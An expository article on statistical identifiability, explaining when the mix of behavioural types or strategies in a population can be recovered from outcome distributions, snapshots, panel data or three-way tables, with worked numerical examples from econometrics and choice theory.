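# Inferring a population's mix of strategies from observed outcomes: when one answer fits and when many do

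## The inference problem and what it means for a mix to be identifiable

In econometrics and game theory, inferring a strategy mix means using the outcomes in a population to work out which rules of behaviour its members follow and what share of them follow each rule. A tax office may know what fraction of households is rich, or an experimenter may know how often subjects cooperated, without knowing how any particular person decides.

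Here, a strategy (or type) is a rule of behaviour that determines how likely an agent is to reach each possible outcome. The strategy mix is the share of the population following each strategy. The observer sees only the outcome distribution, which is the share of agents with each outcome, and has no record of who follows which strategy.

Simple arithmetic gives the outcome distribution for a known mix, but inferring the mix from the outcomes may be impossible because quite different mixes can produce exactly the same distribution. In that case, even a perfect record of everyone's outcomes would not identify the true mix. Economists first encountered this problem when they tried to separate supply curves from demand curves, and psychologists, biologists and statisticians have since encountered versions of it.

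### The equation and a worked example

Suppose that agents can end up with any of n outcomes and can follow any of r strategies. Let M be the table with a row for each outcome and a column for each strategy, in which each entry is the probability that a follower of that strategy reaches that outcome. Let π be the list of shares in the strategy mix and p the list of outcome shares. Then, in a population large enough for individual luck to average out,

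p = Mπ

In words, the outcome distribution is an average of the strategies' own distributions, weighted by how many agents follow each. Statisticians call this a mixture model. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) use the equation in *Identifying Behavioral Types* for consumers whose choices an analyst sees only in aggregate. They point out that the same algebra also describes a single person whose "types" are states of mind at different times.

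The observer knows p and wants to infer π. How much the observer knows about M varies. In the easiest case, theory or earlier experiments supply every entry of M. Kops and colleagues assume only a list of which choices are possible for each type (for example, vegans do not buy meat).

Even the friendliest case can fail. Take a population in which cautious agents end up rich with probability 0.2, moderate agents with probability 0.5 and bold agents with probability 0.8. The observer knows these three numbers and sees that 65% of the population is rich. Writing c, m and b for the cautious, moderate and bold shares,

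0.2c + 0.5m + 0.8b = 0.65

c + m + b = 1

The share of agents who are not rich adds no further equation, since it is one minus the share who are. Replacing m with 1 − c − b turns the first line into 0.5 + 0.3(b − c) = 0.65, so b − c = 0.5. The observer can learn only this difference, so every mix in which the bold share exceeds the cautious share by 0.5 fits perfectly.

Since shares cannot be negative, the possible mixes range from half bold and half moderate to three quarters bold and one quarter cautious. The bold share can therefore lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75, the moderate share from 0 to 0.5 and the cautious share from 0 to 0.25. One cautious and one bold agent together produce one rich person on average (0.2 + 0.8), as do two moderates (0.5 + 0.5). Swapping one pair for the other throughout the population therefore does not change the fraction of rich people.

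### What "identifiable" means

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, gave the name identifiability to the property this example lacks. His first case was a market where an economist records many pairs of price and quantity. Each pair lies where a demand line crosses a supply line, and both lines shift between periods for unobserved reasons. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the two true equations, adds two thirds of one to one third of the other, and presents the result as the demand equation. Any data that satisfy the true equations also satisfy this blend. If the blend has the slope expected of a demand line, no number of observations can show that it is the wrong equation. Swapping two moderates for a cautious and a bold agent is undetectable in the same way.

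Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950) gave the general formulation a year later in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. In their terms, a structure is one complete account of how the data arise, and a model is the set of structures the analyst is willing to consider. In the wealth example, a structure is the table M with one particular mix, and the model is M with all possible mixes. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution for everything observed. A structure is identifiable if the model contains no other structure equivalent to it. So a strategy mix is identifiable if an observer who knew the outcome distribution exactly could rule out every other mix.

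Nobody knows the distribution of observed outcomes exactly. Koopmans and Reiersøl treat exact knowledge as a limit that very large samples approach without reaching. We assume it to find out the most that anyone could learn.

When several mixes fit, they make up the identified set. In the example, this is the whole range of mixes between the two extremes. An identified set can still be informative. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the many senses of "identification" in econometrics, imagines an analyst who sees only what fraction of their budgets households spend on food and wants to know about clothing. If food takes 30% on average, clothing must take between nothing and 70%. Similarly, the observer of wealth knows that at least half the population is bold. The observer also knows the exact gap between the bold and cautious shares, because it is 0.5 in every mix that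 fits. Koopmans and Reiersøl likewise allow a feature of a structure to be identifiable when the structure as a whole is not.

Whether a mix is identifiable can also depend on the true mix. If 80% of the population were rich, the only mix that would fit is everybody bold. We therefore distinguish global identifiability, where the answer is unique for all parameter values, from generic identifiability, where it is unique for all values except a set of measure zero. A value drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of landing in such a set.

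For example, suppose there are two strategies, whose followers become rich with known probabilities q₁ and q₂, and let R be the fraction of the population that is rich. The share following the first strategy is then (R − q₂)/(q₁ − q₂). This formula fails only if q₁ = q₂, because both strategies then lead to wealth equally often and the outcomes can't distinguish them. In the square of possible values of q₁ and q₂, these failures lie on the diagonal. The diagonal has no area, so the mix is generically but not globally identifiable. Koopmans's market is similar once rainfall is included. If rain may shift supply but has no direct effect on demand, the economist can recover the demand line unless the true effect of rain on supply is exactly zero. Kops and colleagues consider generic identifiability often good enough for data analysis. With more strategies and outcomes, the conditions for it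 concern the rank of M.

### Four troubles that are easy to confuse

An estimate of a strategy mix can go wrong because there is too little data, the mix is not identifiable, the model is misspecified, or the model is so flexible that it would have fitted any data. People often treat these as the same problem, although they have different remedies.

Some of the uncertainty comes from sample size and shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the observer of wealth has a random sample of 100 agents, 65 of them rich. The usual 95% confidence interval for the fraction of rich people in the population runs from about 56% to 74%, so the bold share could be anything from 0.19 to 0.91. A sample of 10,000 with the same proportion narrows this range to 0.47 to 0.77, and an unlimited sample narrows it to 0.5 to 0.75. The remaining uncertainty is due to non-identifiability, and more data of the same kind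 cannot reduce it. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Manski (2022) distinguishes statistical problems, which diminish as observations accumulate, from identification problems, which can be reduced only by stronger assumptions or different kinds of data.

In practice, a mix can be identifiable but still hard to estimate. If two strategies make people rich with probabilities 0.64 and 0.66, the mix is identifiable, but a sample of 10,000 people in which 65% are rich is consistent with anywhere between about 3% and 97% of people following either strategy. Econometricians call this weak identification. Manski thinks the name is misleading because the difficulty is one of sampling. The example supports his view, since a sample of a million would narrow the range to between roughly 45% and 55%.

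Misspecification is harder to spot. Before estimating anything, the analyst has to choose a candidate set, the list of strategies the model allows. The model is misspecified if the true explanation lies outside what it allows. If the analyst in the wealth example allows only for cautious and bold agents, the model fits perfectly and gives a unique answer, 75% bold. But if the population is really half moderate and half bold, that answer is wrong, and a larger sample will only make the analyst more confident in it. If the analyst instead allows only for cautious and moderate agents, the mistake is visible in the data, because no mix of those two makes more than 50% of people rich.

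Shortening the candidate set until one answer remains is therefore a poor cure for non-identifiability. Koopmans and Reiersøl wrote that scientific honesty requires the analyst to choose a model based on prior knowledge and perhaps simplicity, not on a wish to identify some interesting quantity. *Statistical Identifiability*, an encyclopedia article, mentions a cautionary example from the study of industrial accidents. Accident counts roughly followed a negative binomial distribution, which arises when each worker has a steady personal accident rate and the rates differ between workers. Researchers assumed that only such a mixture could produce this distribution, and concluded that some people are accident-prone. But it can also arise when workers start out identical and each becomes more likely to have another accident after having one.

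Some misspecification is unavoidable. Koopmans remarked that no model builder believes the model is exactly true, and that the realistic aim is an approximation close enough for its purpose.

The remaining problem is that a model can be too flexible. A good fit is evidence for a model only if the model could have fitted badly, and some widely used models can fit almost any data. Quantal response equilibrium is a theory of games in which random disturbances change the payoff each player attaches to each action. Players therefore often choose the best action but sometimes choose another, and everyone correctly anticipates how often the others do this. The theory has matched behaviour in many laboratory games, but Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that it can match any behaviour in any finite simultaneous-move game, provided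 every action has some chance of being played.

The construction is simple when there are two actions. Suppose that, given how the opponents play, one action is worse by a dollar, yet people choose it 70% of the time. If the disturbance in its favour is a little over a dollar 70% of the time, and negative enough the other 30% to average zero, the theory predicts exactly this 70%. Repeating the same experiment doesn't help, however many times it is done. To test the theory, the researcher has to add assumptions, for instance that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, or that their distribution stays the same across related games, and the test is only as reliable as those assumptions.

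Economists have begun to measure this kind of flexibility. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, fit a model to randomly generated data sets and count it as unrestrictive if it fits nearly all of them well. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, also treats the parameter values that researchers consider plausible as part of a theory, and lets those values differ across the agents in a population. For three theories of how people value lotteries, Einsiedler finds that the formulas exclude little conceivable behaviour, while the usual parameter values exclude most of what the formulas allow. Two of the three theories, read as descriptions of a population, could not produce as much variety as the experimental subjects showed, a failure that would be missed if the theories were judged only by their best fit to average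 behaviour.

A model's flexibility is separate from whether its mix is identifiable. In the wealth example, the model with three strategies and the model with only cautious and bold agents can both fit any fraction of rich people between 20% and 80%. They rule out the same observations, but only the two-strategy model gives a unique mix. Finding a unique mix therefore doesn't show whether a model has passed a serious test. Koopmans and Reiersøl noticed something similar in systems of linear equations, where the data cannot test any of an equation's restrictions if it has only just enough of them to be identifiable.

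### Three kinds of evidence

How much an observer can learn about a mix depends heavily on what sort of observations are available. The wealth example so far uses a snapshot, the outcome distribution at a single moment. Panel data are repeated observations of the same agents. An observer may also see how the population behaves under changed conditions, when something has altered what the strategies lead to. Two mixes that are observationally equivalent in a snapshot can come apart in either of the richer kinds of evidence:

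| What the observer sees | Half moderate, half bold | One quarter cautious, three quarters bold |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot: rich this year | 65% | 65% |
| Panel data: rich in both of two years | 44.5% | 49% |
| Changed conditions: rich after a crash | 40% | 27.5% |

The panel figures assume that agents keep their strategies and that a person's luck in one year does not affect their luck in the next. A bold agent is then rich in both years with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, a moderate agent with probability 0.25 and a cautious one with probability 0.04. The observer needs to follow the same individuals, because two separate snapshots, one from each year, would both show 65% and add no new information. The assumption about luck also matters, because fortunes tend to last, and the calculation would be wrong if wealth persisted for reasons other than strategy.

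In the last row, a crash cuts a bold agent's chance of being rich from 0.8 to 0.3 and leaves the others' chances unchanged. Before the crash, an observer had no practical need to know which mix was the true one, because both gave the same forecast. Koopmans made this point in explaining why identification is worth the trouble. Knowing the distribution is enough for prediction as long as the underlying structure stays the same. Once a new tax or a shift in tastes changes it, the forecaster needs to know the parts of that structure. Kops and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which a policymaker wants to widen consumers' options. Some consumers will look at everything on offer, some at a few things, and others will stick with what they have, so the effect of the policy depends on how many there are of each.

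The same thing can happen with a single opponent. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a pot of money and the other accepts or rejects, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Responders who reject low offers may resent unfairness, or they may want a reputation for toughness that will pay off later. Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, describes a model where only the sum of the two motives affects what the responder does. A responder with a fairness motive of 0.15 and a reputation motive of 0.05 rejects any offer below 0.2 of the pot, and so does a responder with the two numbers reversed. If both players know that they will never meet again, the reputation motive disappears. The first responder then rejects offers below 0.15, while the second accepts anything above 0.05. A proposer who faces the first responder but was confident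 from the start that reputation was the main motive will offer too little and get nothing, however many earlier games the proposer has watched. A proposer who makes the opposite mistake loses less, because the second responder accepts the offer and the proposer only gives away more than necessary.

Evidence from changed conditions also has a weakness, because the observer needs it before those conditions have been observed. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, explains that data can reveal a model's failures within the range of observed conditions but not outside it. When models make the same predictions within that range but different ones outside it, researchers can argue about which model is more plausible or collect data where the predictions differ.

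## When a single snapshot determines the mix

A snapshot can determine the mix if the strategies' outcome distributions differ in the right way and the observer knows enough about them. Having as many outcomes as strategies is not sufficient.

### When the observer knows every entry of M

Take the cautious, moderate and bold agents again, and suppose the observer can now also tell ruin from a middling fortune. M might then look like this:

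| | Cautious | Moderate | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Middling | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rich | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The extra detail does not help, because the moderate column is the exact average of the cautious and bold columns. Replacing two moderate agents with one cautious and one bold agent still leaves the outcome shares unchanged. For example, a population that is half moderate and half bold ends up 15% ruined, 20% middling and 65% rich, and so does one that is a quarter cautious and three quarters bold.

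Now change the moderate column to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Moderates get rich as often as before but face ruin more often, and the half-moderate population is now 25% ruined while the other is still at 15%. Every snapshot now has at most one explanation. If 12% of agents are ruined, 44% middling and 44% rich, for example, then

0.3m + 0.2b = 0.12

0.8c + 0.2m = 0.44

c + m + b = 1

The first line gives b = 0.6 − 1.5m and the second gives c = 0.55 − 0.25m. Substituting both into the third gives m = 0.2, so the population is 50% cautious, 20% moderate and 30% bold.

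A single snapshot is enough to determine any mix if and only if the strategies' outcome distributions, the columns of M, are linearly independent. This means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. If two different mixes π and π′ produce the same outcomes, then M(π − π′) = 0, so the columns are not independent. Conversely, if the columns are not independent, some weights that are not all zero combine them to zero. These weights sum to zero because each column sums to one. Adding a small multiple of them to any mix in which every strategy is present therefore gives a different mix with the same outcomes.

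In matrix terms, the rank of M must equal the number of strategies. This is impossible if there are more strategies than outcomes, as there were when the observer saw only who was rich.

If the columns are only barely independent, identification is weak: the mix is unique, but estimating it takes a very large sample.

### When the observer knows only the family

The same condition applies to continuous outcomes such as income. *Identifiability of mixtures* proves it for any finite list of known distributions. Often, though, the observer knows only the family the distributions come from, and has to work out which members are present as well as their shares. Yakowitz and Spragins showed in 1968 that this is possible for finite mixtures exactly when the family is linearly independent, and Yakowitz (1969) restates the result in *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures*.

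Teicher (1963) proved in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* that a finite mix of normal distributions can be identified from the exact overall distribution. If a population consists of a few groups and incomes within each group follow a bell curve, the overall distribution determines the number of groups and each group's mean, spread and size. Intuitively, at high enough incomes, the group with the widest spread (or, among equally wide groups, the highest mean) outnumbers all the others by any chosen factor, so no combination of the others can match it.

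A single snapshot may not determine the mix when outcomes within each group are uniformly distributed. If incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the population may be a single group or two equal groups, one spread evenly from 0 to 50 and the other from 50 to 100. Yakowitz lists the binomial family as another case where the mix can't be determined. This family describes the number of successes in a fixed number of trials, and whether someone is rich is a binomial outcome with one trial.

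A single snapshot determines a mix of normal distributions only under two assumptions, which the snapshot itself may not support. First, the number of groups must be finite, because a wide bell curve is also a mixture of infinitely many narrower ones whose centres are themselves normally distributed. Second, each group must be normal. If incomes in a single homogeneous group are skewed, an analyst who assumes normality will tend to find two or more groups.

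### When the observer knows only who can choose what

Kops and colleagues give the analyst only a list of possible choices. They start with an example of three types and three options, which we can illustrate with a canteen that sells vegan soup, cheese rolls and meat pies. Vegans can take only soup, vegetarians can take soup or a cheese roll, and omnivores can take anything. The analyst doesn't know how often vegetarians or omnivores pick each dish.

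Their main condition concerns matchings. A matching assigns each type a different option that it might choose. In the canteen, vegans must get the soup, which leaves cheese rolls for vegetarians and pies for omnivores, so there is exactly one matching. According to the theorem, the mix is generically identifiable if and only if a matching exists. If there is only one, the mix is globally identifiable, and if there is none, identification fails whatever the probabilities are.

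Hall's marriage theorem (1935) gives another way to check. A matching exists exactly when every group of types has at least as many possible options among them as there are types in the group. If the analyst split vegans into young and old, those two types would share only one option, soup, and no amount of data on dishes sold could separate them.

The proof uses the determinant of M, which for a square table is zero exactly when the columns are dependent. The determinant is a sum of products, each with a plus or minus sign. Each product contains one entry from every column and no two from the same row, so it corresponds to giving each type its own option. The product is nonzero only if that assignment is a matching. With no matching, every product is zero, so the determinant is zero. With one matching, exactly one product is nonzero, so the determinant is nonzero. With several, the products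 may cancel, but only for a set of entry values with measure zero.

Several matchings don't prevent identification if their products all have the same sign, because the products then can't cancel. Two products have the same sign if an even number of swaps turns one matching into the other, where a swap exchanges the options of two types. If two types can each choose either of two options, the two matchings are one swap apart. Their products have opposite signs and cancel when the types have the same choice probabilities, which is the diagonal q₁ = q₂ from the earlier two-strategy example. Now suppose there are three types, the first able to choose x or y, the second y or z, and the third z or x. The two matchings are two swaps apart, so their products have the same sign and the mix is globally identifiable.

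In a February 2026 version of the paper, Kops and colleagues made this parity condition their test for global identifiability. The test required a set of options, equal in number to the types, whose matchings all differ by an even number of swaps. This is correct when there are as many options as types, but too strict when there are more options. For example, with five types and ten options, each open to a different trio of types, every selection of five options fails the parity test, yet the columns of M are independent for all values.

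The July 2026 revision replaces parity with a condition that covers this case. The mix is globally identifiable if and only if no two non-overlapping groups of types have the same combined set of options. If two different mixes gave the same outcomes, the types with larger shares in one would have to offset the types with larger shares in the other at every option, so the two groups would need to have the same combined options. In the example with ten options, the smaller of any two non-overlapping groups has at most two types. Some trio therefore includes a member of the other group but none of the smaller one, so the option open to that trio is available to the other group but not to the smaller one.

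### What the matching theorem leaves open

The canteen's sales figures are not enough to work out how many customers are vegan. There are six possible pairs of type and dish, each with an unknown probability that a customer of that type chooses that dish. Each type's probabilities sum to one, so only three of the six are free. The mix adds two more unknowns, making five. The sales figures are three shares that sum to one, so they supply only two equations for these five unknowns.

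Suppose soup makes up 60% of sales, cheese rolls 30% and pies 10%. These figures fit a population of 30% vegans, 50% vegetarians and 20% omnivores. In this population, vegetarians split evenly between soup and cheese rolls, while omnivores choose pies half the time and each of the other dishes a quarter of the time. The figures also fit 10% vegans, 40% vegetarians and 50% omnivores, if vegetarians behave as before and omnivores choose soup 60% of the time and each other dish 20% of the time. The figures show only that fewer than 60% of customers are vegan and more than 10% are omnivores.

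The paper defines a model as globally identifiable if different parameter values always give different observations, and it counts the unknown entries of M among the parameters. The canteen model can't meet that definition. The theorem is narrower because its proof holds M fixed. It shows that when the matching condition holds, different mixes give different outcomes for almost every M, so an analyst who knew the entries from another source could recover the mix. The abstract's phrase "minimal and purely qualitative prior knowledge" makes the result sound more useful for a single snapshot than it is.

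If every type is present, the shares alone determine the mix only when no two types can choose the same option. If vegetarians and omnivores both buy soup, the analyst can always relabel a few of the vegetarian soup buyers as omnivores and adjust the unknown probabilities to match. When no option is shared, the analyst can find the mix just by adding up the sales of each type's dishes. The matching condition is still worth checking first, because when it fails, even learning all of M would not determine the mix.

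### When choices depend on a hidden state

Assuming more about where the probabilities in M come from can reduce the number of unknowns. In the type-state model that Kops and colleagues study, each type makes a fixed choice in each state, a circumstance shared by all types. The analyst knows what each type would do in each state but sees only total choices across all states. The only unknowns in M are then the probabilities of the states.

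Suppose some customers drink tea on cold days and coffee on warm days, while the rest do the opposite. A cold day is a separating state because each type makes a different choice in it. Kops and colleagues prove that one separating state is enough to make the mix generically identifiable. If 70% of days are cold and tea makes up 58% of drinks, then 70% of customers drink tea on cold days, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The analyst needs the weather records because without them, the analyst would have one equation for two unknowns, the mix and the frequency of cold days.

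The one exception is when exactly half of all days are cold, because tea then makes up half of the drinks whatever the mix. This is a single point with measure zero, but an even split could plausibly occur in practice, and an experimenter who sets the state by tossing a coin would always produce one.

Separation is sufficient but not necessary for a single snapshot to determine the mix. In one of the paper's examples, with three types and two states, some pair of types chooses alike in each state, but the pair is different in each. The columns of M are still linearly independent as long as both states sometimes occur.

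In another example, with four types, two states and four options, the mix is non-identifiable for all values. In the canteen's terms, people choose ice cream or salad on warm days and soup or stew on cold days, and the four types are the four possible combinations of these habits. An analyst who knows the weather can work out from total sales what fraction of people choose ice cream when it is warm and what fraction choose soup when it is cold, but not how often the same person does both. If both fractions are one half, perhaps everyone who chooses ice cream also chooses soup, perhaps none of them do, or perhaps all four types are equally common.

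Kops and colleagues trace such failures to chains of changes that cancel out. If a few ice-cream-and-soup people become ice-cream-and-stew people, warm-day sales stay the same, but a few cold-day sales shift from soup to stew. If the same number of salad-and-stew people then become salad-and-soup people, warm-day sales still don't change, and cold-day sales return to what they were.

This example would have passed the original matching test, because each of the four types can be matched to a different dish. For almost all tables M with these possible choices, the columns are independent. But assuming that everyone experiences the same weather restricts M to the exceptions, where the columns are dependent. Generic identifiability is therefore reassuring only if the theory's assumptions don't make the exceptions likely.

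### How many options people consider

A theory of behaviour can also supply all of M's entries. *Inferring Cognitive Heterogeneity from Aggregate Choices* (Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues, 2020) does this for limited attention. People often choose without looking at everything on offer, and the question is how many options they look at, given only each option's overall share of choices from a single menu.

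In their main model, a person's type is the number of options they can consider. Someone who can consider γ out of n options looks at a random set of that size, with all such sets equally likely, and picks the best one in it. The chance of picking the kth best option is then

C(n − k, γ − 1) / C(n, γ)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top of the fraction counts the sets in which the kth best option has only worse ones for company.

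With three options, a person who considers one picks each option a third of the time. A person who considers two picks the best option two thirds of the time, the second best a third of the time and the worst never. A person who considers all three always picks the best. Suppose the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, as in the canteen, and that everyone considers at least one option. Only people who consider one option ever pick the worst. They do so a third of the time, so the worst option's 10% share means they make up 30% of the population. They also account for 10 of the 30 percentage points that go to the second-best option. The other 20 must come from people who consider two options, who pick the second best a third of the time and so make up 60% of the population. The remaining 10% consider all three.

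Dardanoni and colleagues show that this bottom-up calculation works for a menu of any size. The one limitation is that people who can consider more options than the menu contains look the same as people who can consider exactly that many.

The possible choices and the shares are the same as in the canteen. One type can choose only the top option, one can choose either of the top two, and one can choose any of the three. The mix is unique this time only because the theory specifies how likely each type is to choose each option, so the answer depends on those probabilities being right. If people who consider two options picked the second best 40% of the time instead of a third, the same shares would imply that 20% of people consider everything, not 10%.

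A different theory can also give a different unique answer. The supplement to the paper describes a simple model of satisficing, or settling for something good enough, in which some people insist on the best option, some choose at random between the best two, and some choose at random among all three. Applied to the same shares, it gives the last row below:

| What the analyst assumes | Chooses only the best | Chooses from the best two | Chooses from all three |
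|---|---|---|---|
| Only which choices are possible | under 60% | under 90% | over 10% |
| Random attention | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Satisficing | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Both theories fit this snapshot perfectly, so we can't tell from it which is right. A snapshot with shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, for example, would fit the satisficing model but rule out the attention model, which would need 30% of people to consider one option and 90% to consider two. That is impossible because the two groups add up to more than 100%.

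Dardanoni and colleagues also study a version in which a person notices each option independently with some probability, and this probability varies across the population. The shares from a menu of n options then determine the first n moments of its distribution (the average, the average square and so on), but different distributions can have the same first n moments. Suppose 50% of people choose the better of two options, 20% choose the other and 30% choose neither. These shares fit a population in which half the people notice each option with probability 0.28 and the other half with probability 0.72 (to two decimals). They also fit one in which 10% notice nothing, 10% notice everything and the rest notice each option half the time. A longer menu narrows the possibilities. If the noticing probabilities come from a known grid of values and the analyst knows how many distinct values occur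 in the population, a menu with at least twice that many options determines the distribution.

### Which assumptions about tastes carry the result

The calculations above assume that everyone ranks the options in the same order. The analyst doesn't need to know the order in advance, because better options get larger shares as long as some people consider exactly two options. Dardanoni and colleagues think a common ranking is plausible when people compare shops selling the same product or banks offering fixed deposits, since price or interest rate will largely determine the ranking. It is much less plausible for novels or holidays.

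The ranking must also have no ties. A 2018 draft of the paper gives an example with four options in which everyone is indifferent between the middle two. Those two then get equal shares, so the analyst has one fewer equation and can no longer tell from the data how many people consider two, three or four options.

When people's tastes differ, the mix is still identifiable for almost all distributions of tastes, provided the analyst knows how common each ranking is and tastes are unrelated to attention. One exception is when all rankings are equally common, because every option then gets the same share however much attention people pay. The analyst might learn the distribution of tastes from a separate experiment in which people are sure to look at everything.

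If the distribution of tastes is unknown, the method can't determine the mix, even for two options. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. This could happen because everyone looked at both and 60% preferred A. It could also happen if everyone prefers A but 80% of people look at only one option, picked at random. Half of that 80%, or 40% of everyone, would then see only B and choose it.

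The 2018 draft avoids this problem by assuming a particular formula for tastes and using data on how choices respond when the options' characteristics vary. In simulations with 100 markets of 10,000 people each, its method estimated the share of people at each level of attention with a typical error of less than one percentage point. The simulated people followed the assumed model exactly, so the simulations tested the estimation method but not the assumptions. The published paper doesn't assume a particular distribution of tastes, but it requires a record of the same people's choices on three occasions.

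## What repeated observation of the same agents adds

Suppose two populations both cooperate half the time. In one, half the agents always cooperate and the other half never do. In the other, every agent tosses a coin each round to decide. One round can't distinguish them, because both show 50% cooperation. An observer who follows the same agents into a second round can tell them apart, because 50% of the first population cooperates twice, but only 25% of the second does.

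The second round helps because it shows how often the same agent repeats an action. If an agent cooperates with a fixed probability q in every round, regardless of what happened before, it cooperates in all of the first k rounds with probability qᵏ. The share of the population that does so is therefore the average of qᵏ, the kth moment of the distribution of q. Watching everyone for t rounds reveals the first t moments and, as Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) point out in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, nothing more.

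Two moments are enough to identify the coin-tossers. The average of q is 0.5 and the average of q² is 0.25, so q has no variance and every agent must have q = 0.5. An observer who took each agent's record at face value would wrongly conclude that a quarter of the population always cooperates and a quarter never does.

With more strategies the trouble returns. In Mix A, half the agents cooperate with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8. In Mix B, 18% never cooperate, 64% cooperate half the time and 18% always cooperate. The first three moments are 0.5, 0.34 and 0.26 in both mixes, so they look identical for three rounds. The fourth moments differ (0.2056 and 0.22), and a fourth round separates them:

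| Over four rounds, agents who | Mix A | Mix B |
|---|---|---|
| take the same action throughout | 41.1% | 44.0% |
| make one exception | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| split evenly between the two actions | 15.4% | 24.0% |

An observer needs about 2,300 agents to detect the gap in the top row (for a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting it). The gap in the middle row is much wider, so about 140 agents are enough.

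### How many rounds a mix needs

A mix of K types has 2K − 1 unknowns, made up of K cooperation probabilities and K − 1 free shares. Each round adds one moment and therefore one equation, so identifying the mix takes at least 2K − 1 rounds. Teicher showed in the early 1960s that this many rounds is also enough, as long as the alternative mixes have no more than K types. In *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2016) proved the same rule for outcomes of any kind, without assuming anything about the types' distributions. They also showed that no smaller number of rounds works for every mix.

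For two types, the calculation is short. Take the three moments that Mix A and Mix B share, and look for a quadratic q² + bq + c that is zero at both types' cooperation probabilities. Its average over the population must be zero, and so must the average of q times the quadratic:

0.34 + 0.5b + c = 0

0.26 + 0.34b + 0.5c = 0

These give b = −1 and c = 0.16. The roots of q² − q + 0.16 are 0.2 and 0.8. Average cooperation lies midway between them, so each type makes up half the population. In *The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem, with Application to Topic Models*, Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues (2020) trace this method to Prony in 1795 and analyse how well it works for any number of types.

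The answer is Mix A only because the calculation assumed two types. Mix B has three types and fits the same moments. Vandermeulen and Scott show that ruling out all other mixes, with any number of types, requires one more round, for a total of 2K. Four rounds are enough for Mix A because (q − 0.2)²(q − 0.8)² is zero for agents at 0.2 or 0.8 and positive for everyone else, and the first four moments determine its average. In Mix A the average is zero, so every agent must be at 0.2 or 0.8. In Mix B it is 0.0144, so the fourth moment distinguishes the two mixes.

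An observer who already knows how likely each of K types is to cooperate needs only K − 1 rounds to infer their shares. Two years of data were therefore enough to separate mixes of three types of agents (cautious, moderate and bold).

### Identifiable mixes that are almost impossible to estimate

Even with enough rounds, telling two mixes apart can take an unrealistic number of agents. If all the strategies in Mix A and Mix B move three times closer to 0.5, Mix A becomes half at 0.4 and half at 0.6, and Mix B becomes 18% at one third, 64% at one half and 18% at two thirds. Four rounds still separate them in principle, but the share of agents who make one exception is now 49.9% in Mix A and 49.8% in Mix B, and detecting that difference takes nearly a million agents. The gap between the fourth moments shrinks with the fourth power of the distance between strategies, so it is 81 times smaller,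 and the sample needed grows with the square of that factor.

The problem gets worse with more types. The sample size that Gordon and colleagues prove sufficient grows as the smallest gap between cooperation probabilities narrows, and the exponent of that growth is proportional to the number of types. The sample size also grows with the inverse square of the rarest type's share. Rabani, Schulman and Swamy (2012) proved in *Learning Mixtures of Arbitrary Distributions over Large Discrete Domains* that any method needs a number of agents that grows exponentially with the number of types in the worst case, even if the observer watches each agent for several times the minimum number of rounds.

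Allowing for too many types is costly too. Suppose the analyst allows m types but the truth is close to a mix of only m₀. Heinrich and Kahn (2015), in *Minimax rates for finite mixture estimation*, showed that, for a broad class of identifiable mixtures, the worst-case error with n observations then shrinks no faster than

n^(−1/(4(m − m₀) + 2))

When m equals m₀, the error follows the square-root rule, so halving it takes four times as much data. If the analyst allows two types and the true population is close to having only one, halving the error takes 64 times as much data. With three types allowed, it takes 1,024 times as much.

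An analyst can also estimate the whole distribution of q without assuming a number of types. Frederic Lord studied this problem in the 1960s with test scores, where each person answers a few questions and q is the chance of a correct answer. A natural measure of error is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average change in agents' q that would turn the estimated distribution into the true one. Tian and colleagues prove that after t rounds, however many agents there are, every method has an expected error above 1/(4t) for some populations. Mix A and Mix B are 0.264 apart on this measure, so any estimate based on three rounds must be at least 0.132 away from one of them.

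Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, show that maximum likelihood, which picks a distribution that makes the data most probable, comes within a constant factor of this limit when there are many agents and few rounds. Treating each agent's observed frequency as its true probability leaves a larger error, of order 1/√t. However, many distributions can reach the same maximum, so an analyst who reports only the one the software returned omits others that fit equally well.

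### Kruskal's theorem on three-way tables

When every round is the same and has only two outcomes, the number of times an agent cooperated contains all the information about that agent. With richer observations, three occasions can be enough to infer the mix, whatever the number of types. The central result is a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) shows how widely it applies.

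Suppose an observer records what each agent does on three occasions, which may offer different options. Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the tables of the types' choice probabilities on each occasion, all of them unknown. If an agent's choices are independent given their type, the share of the population that chooses u, then v, then w is

S(u, v, w) = Σᵢ πᵢ M₁(u, i) M₂(v, i) M₃(w, i)

where the sum runs over the r types. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number I such that every set of I columns is linearly independent. Kruskal's theorem says that if every type is present and

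I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

then S determines the mix and all three tables, up to the order in which the types are listed. For example, the condition holds if all the types' columns are independent on two of the occasions and no two types behave alike on the third, since r + r + 2 = 2r + 2.

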